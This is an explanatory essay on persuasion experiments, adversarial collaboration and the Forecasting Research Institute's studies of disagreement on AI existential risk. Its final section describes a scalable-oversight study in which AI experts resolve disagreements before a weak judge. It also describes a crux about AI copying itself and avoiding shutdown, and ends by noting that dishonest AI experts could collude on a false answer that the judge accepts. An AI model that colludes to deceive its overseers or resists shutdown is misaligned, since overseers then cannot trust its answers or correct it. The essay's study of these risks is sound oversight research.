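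Developers increasingly need such tests. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, providers of the most capable models commit to assessing harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. They have to estimate how well a model could manipulate people, preferably without manipulating anyone who hasn't agreed to it. The EU's AI Act goes further for AI systems in use and, as Jaidka and Ahmed summarise it, prohibits purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and impair informed decisions.

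Under either rule, users might not learn when a company is experimenting on them. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research condemned the Zurich experiment but thought companies were probably running many more unethical experiments with less oversight. It asked regulators to support transparency about experiments on the public, whoever runs them.

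### People who never agreed

A judge's consent can't cover everyone an argument affects. The Zurich accounts earned more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, so many people besides the original posters had presumably read and approved of their comments. The Coalition said the accounts also harmed the forum and the marginalised groups they impersonated. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people. The moderators could have raised these concerns beforehand, and said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first.

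Outsiders have more at stake when the judge makes decisions for others. Even the small effect of covert persuasion in the universal basic income study could matter in a close election, according to the researchers, and the result would affect everyone, including voters whom nobody had tried to persuade. The Future Fund agreed to let entrants change its mind, but the people its grants were meant to protect had no say. If a misleading essay had lowered its estimate of the risk, the fund might have spent less on AI safety, and other people would have borne most of the added risk. A regulator who approves an AI system after hearing only from its developer exposes the public in the same way.

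These people can't realistically consent to every argument a decision-maker hears. But they can object if the decision-maker publishes the arguments and allows time for replies before acting. The Future Fund required entrants to publish their analyses, which would have given outsiders some chance to answer them.

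## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree decide together what evidence would settle the question. Critics of a published argument, by contrast, can respond only after its author has chosen the evidence.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was an early champion of the method. As Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) recount in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, he argued in 2003 that it would bring science closer to the ideal of a "cumulative social product". Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has since worked on several such projects. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues describe roughly this procedure:

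1. Each side shows that it can describe the other's view fairly.
2. Before seeing any results, both sides agree on what kinds of data would move each of them towards the other.
3. They carry out the test. A neutral umpire may enforce the rules.

For example, Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, tested three rival views: that conservatives' political beliefs respond least to evidence, that extremists' do, and that everyone's respond about equally. They registered their plans in advance and studied 6,181 Americans. They summarized the outcome in the paper's subtitle, "The Answer Depends on the Question".

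Participants in an adversarial collaboration are both advocates and judges, which changes their incentives. In a debate, the debaters gain nothing by conceding, but the judge has no case to defend. A collaborator has to decide whether an opponent's evidence is good enough, and loses face by saying that it is. Committing in advance to which results would change their minds is meant to counter this, because colleagues can compare what participants promised with what they later concede. A participant can still avoid losing by declaring that no feasible result would matter, but everyone can see that refusal.

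Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Another said the data had supported their own side and the other team had been "slow to come around". All 29 came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the sample excludes collaborations that broke down.

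### The 2022 tournament

Scientists can often run the agreed test within a year or two, but people who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100 can't. The Forecasting Research Institute, run by Tetlock, Karger and Rosenberg, therefore first tested whether discussion alone would bring the two sides closer. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting by 169 people, roughly half of them experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and the rest superforecasters. The organisers wrote the questions, so this was not yet a full adversarial collaboration.

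Each person first made forecasts alone. Experts and superforecasters then worked in separate teams before the organisers combined the two kinds of team. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage.

The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction. Such explanations are easy to reward when a question resolves soon. For questions about 2100, the organisers instead tested bonuses for people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

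After all this discussion, the median forecasts for 2100 were still far apart.

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. Both groups put the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't simply more alarmed about everything. The two groups also agreed that AI would advance quickly, with median dates for a very capable system of 2046 (experts) and 2060 (superforecasters).

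Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one said that replies often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten the details. Another doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects well in written threads and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. A reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

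Some of the questions have since resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

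The experts also expected more progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, but were less accurate there. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show that the experts are right about extinction. A superforecaster whose low estimate depended on expecting slow AI progress now has a good reason to raise it, but we can't tell from the scores how many estimates depended on that. The next set of questions resolves in 2030.

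### The 2023 collaboration on AI risk

The institute's follow-up addressed several of the complaints. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, it brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all taken part in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project, recommended many of them.

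The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants wrote on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for *cruxes*, which here meant questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. These questions would usually resolve by 2030. Moderators guided about 35 of the calls.

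The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The two changes are much closer in size when measured by odds, since the concerned group's odds fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. But the sceptics' mean fell, so the direction of their change depends on whether one uses the median or the mean.

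Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but discussion may not have caused much of this change. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began. Without a control group that followed the news but skipped the discussions, Rosenberg and colleagues can't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news.

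The sceptics' tiny probabilities are also hard to interpret. A reader of the tournament report pointed to an experiment in which members of the public estimated the chance of extinction as about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee, speaking personally, thought practised forecasters would be less affected. Even a much smaller effect could be larger than the difference between 0.10% and 0.12%.

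### How much a crux would move someone

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For 33 of the best, each participant spent about ten minutes estimating how likely the event was and what their credence in catastrophe would be if it happened. They spent about an hour on each of four questions.

These answers are enough to calculate how far a participant expects to move before anyone knows what will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant with a credence of 25%. The participant thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and would lower their credence to 6.2%. Their credence if it doesn't happen follows from conservation of expected evidence:

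(0.25 − 0.20 × 0.062) / 0.80 = 0.297.

So there is a 20% chance of falling 18.8 points and an 80% chance of rising 4.7 points. The average change is zero, because 0.20 × 18.8 and 0.80 × 4.7 both come to 3.76. The average *size* of the change is 3.76 + 3.76, or about 7.5 points.

The institute calls the expected effect on one person's belief the crux's *value of information*. To make it comparable between people, the researchers express it as a share of what an oracle would provide by revealing whether the catastrophe will happen. One way to calculate this uses H(x), the measure of uncertainty that appears in Jensen-Shannon divergence:

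- **Uncertainty now:** H(0.25) = 0.811.
- **Expected uncertainty in 2030:** 0.20 × H(0.062) + 0.80 × H(0.297) = 0.769.
- **Expected reduction:** 0.042, or about 5% of the 0.811 that the oracle would remove.

In a matching example, a sceptic whose estimate is 1% would raise it to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance (the crux) happened, and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. The average change is less than one point, but the crux is worth about 9% as much as the oracle. At least half the participants in each group had a crux worth 5% to 10% as much as the oracle, or more. An event that would leave someone's estimate at 3% whether or not it happened would be worth nothing to them, even if people often argued about it.

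A second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is the expected change in the gap between two people's views. One of the best cruxes for narrowing that gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

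In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their credence in catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. An ideal judge who starts at 0.1% can expect such a rise at most 10% of the time.

An invented example shows what it means to expect a gap to close. Suppose the sceptic's opponent is a concerned participant who gives the METR finding a 50% chance, and who would go from 25% to 30% if it happened and to 20% if it didn't. The gap between them is now 24.9 points. It would widen to 29 points with the finding and narrow to 19.9 without it. The sceptic, who is almost sure there will be no finding, expects a gap of 20.0 points, while the concerned participant expects 24.5.

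Two people who disagree both expect to end up closer together, but each expects the other's credence to move toward their own. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, since nobody can expect their own credence to change in a particular direction. For the same reason, if they agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect learning whether it happened to bring them closer on average, even if it would greatly change both their beliefs. To close a gap, they have to look for events whose probability they disagree about.

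Finding such events by 2030 was difficult. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Some popular subjects of argument, including AI's near-term economic effects, were weak cruxes. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Following trusted colleagues may be sensible if they would change their minds only for good reasons, but it can't settle the disagreement if everyone waits for someone else to move first.

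### Why so few minds changed

Poor communication explains little of the result. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their summaries of the opposing case largely matched what its supporters had written. Both groups reported, for example, that sceptics think it is very hard to kill everyone. Summarising an argument is a fairly weak test of understanding, and some participants still complained of being misunderstood. But Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 had not.

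The lack of movement doesn't show that the arguments were bad, either. The sceptics had spent months on the subject in the tournament, and the concerned participants worked on it or knew it well, so both groups had probably taken most of the arguments into account already.

Stubbornness is harder to rule out. Karger and colleagues write that the tournament result would be puzzling if participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, but less puzzling if they looked for evidence confirming their views when nobody could soon prove them wrong. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. Both patterns would also fit people who sincerely believed the danger was real, obvious and decades away.

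Participants in the 2023 collaboration recorded what they would believe if particular events happened, so researchers can ask them again in 2030 and check whether they changed their minds as they said they would. A sceptic who promised to move to 1% after a METR finding but stays at 0.1% will need a good explanation, as will a concerned participant who promised to become less worried if the finding never came but stays just as worried. This check is the main advantage of asking for commitments beforehand, and a before-and-after survey can't provide it.

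The evidence best supports the view that the two groups disagree about the long run. The sceptics gave a 90% probability that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the probability of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

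That last comparison makes the two groups look closer than they are on the original question, because it included outcomes such as very low human well-being as well as extinction. On whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the medians were still 1% for sceptics and 32% for concerned participants. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. No single event by 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better.

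The project was partly successful because it showed where the two groups disagree. Policymakers now know that many sceptics doubt that the danger will arrive quickly more than they doubt that it exists. One sceptic argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. If others agree, the two groups may agree more about policy than about the risk. But a funder still can't tell from the project whether the risk is nearer to 0.12% or 20%.

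### Rewarding cruxes instead of persuasion

A prize for changing a judge's mind rewards rhetoric if rhetoric works. People rewarded for finding a crux, a question whose answer would change minds, have much less reason to use rhetoric, because their score depends on what others say would change their minds. Flattering those others or hiding evidence from them doesn't make the question more informative. Advocates on both sides can also win together, and work that changes nobody's belief today can still score well.

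Scores are available immediately, so people don't have to wait until 2100 to learn which questions deserve more attention. Rosenberg and colleagues have invited readers to submit cruxes that score higher than their best ones. A low score is also useful, since it can keep two sides from spending months on a question neither cares about.

The method depends heavily on honest answers. A participant who wants to seem open-minded can promise to change their mind a lot after an event they privately consider impossible. Weighting each promised change by the event's probability limits this trick, but the participant can inflate the probability too. Participants may also picture different events when they read the same question. If the question is about an AI system resisting being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless test result that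 technically counts.

The scores also don't measure how much several surprises together would change people's minds, because the researchers asked about cruxes one at a time. Each surprise might explain only 5% of the gap, but several together could explain much more, or little more than one if they all provide the same evidence.

### AI experts that resolve their own disagreements

The same idea has now reached AI oversight. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a conference paper from July 2026, two AI experts try to resolve a disagreement before a weaker model judges the result:

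1. The experts answer a difficult multiple-choice question independently. The researchers keep questions where the experts disagree and one of them is right.
2. Each expert reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the premise, step or smaller question on which the two arguments differ.
3. Each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five turns.
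5. The judge reads the whole exchange and chooses an answer.

In the debate version, each expert had to defend its first answer throughout. The researchers used 620 questions, two pairs of experts (GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking) and two small models as judges.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two experts arguing independently | 57.0% |
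| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the stronger expert | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than tossing a coin between the two experts' answers. A simplified version of the paper's formula shows why a weak judge might do better when the experts cooperate:

accuracy ≈ P(experts agree on the right answer) + P(experts still disagree) × *q*,

where *q* is the judge's chance of picking the right answer when the experts disagree. In a debate they always disagree, so accuracy is simply *q*, which is about one half for a judge who can't follow the arguments. Cooperation lets the experts settle most questions themselves.

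The last row of the table could mean that the weaker expert was just deferring to the stronger one. To check this, the researchers also used a sample in which each expert was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set. Its accuracy averaged about 59% across all 12, compared with 42% for debate, so the discussion did more than identify the stronger expert.

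However, the judge contributed very little. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. In the cases the researchers examined, the judge could have rejected the agreed answer but accepted it 605 times out of 607. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore have come from what the paper calls *agreement traps*, where the expert who is right gives in to the one who is wrong.

The experts' confidence also gave little warning of their wrong answers. The researchers counted "high" confidence as 0.75 and "medium" as 0.5, so a wrong answer had a squared error of 0.56 if the expert's confidence was high and 0.25 if it was medium. The average squared error for wrong answers was between 0.41 and 0.55, which means the experts were often highly confident when they were wrong.

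The traps reduced accuracy most on the hardest set of questions, from Humanity's Last Exam. With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, judges answered about 38% of these questions correctly after disagreement resolution, compared with 57% to 58% after reading two independent arguments. Claude alone answered 64% correctly, so talking to GPT-4o evidently led it to abandon many correct answers.

With the same two experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges but did worse than debate by about 3 points for the stronger ones. These models are all old by late-2026 standards, so the judge strength at which debate becomes the better choice may have changed.

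The researchers assume that both experts are trying to find the truth, and suggest that dishonest experts would defeat either protocol. I think cooperation is more vulnerable to dishonesty than debate. A debater who spots a lie gains by exposing it, but two dishonest experts who are supposed to reach agreement can agree on a false answer, and a judge who accepts nearly every agreement will accept that one too.
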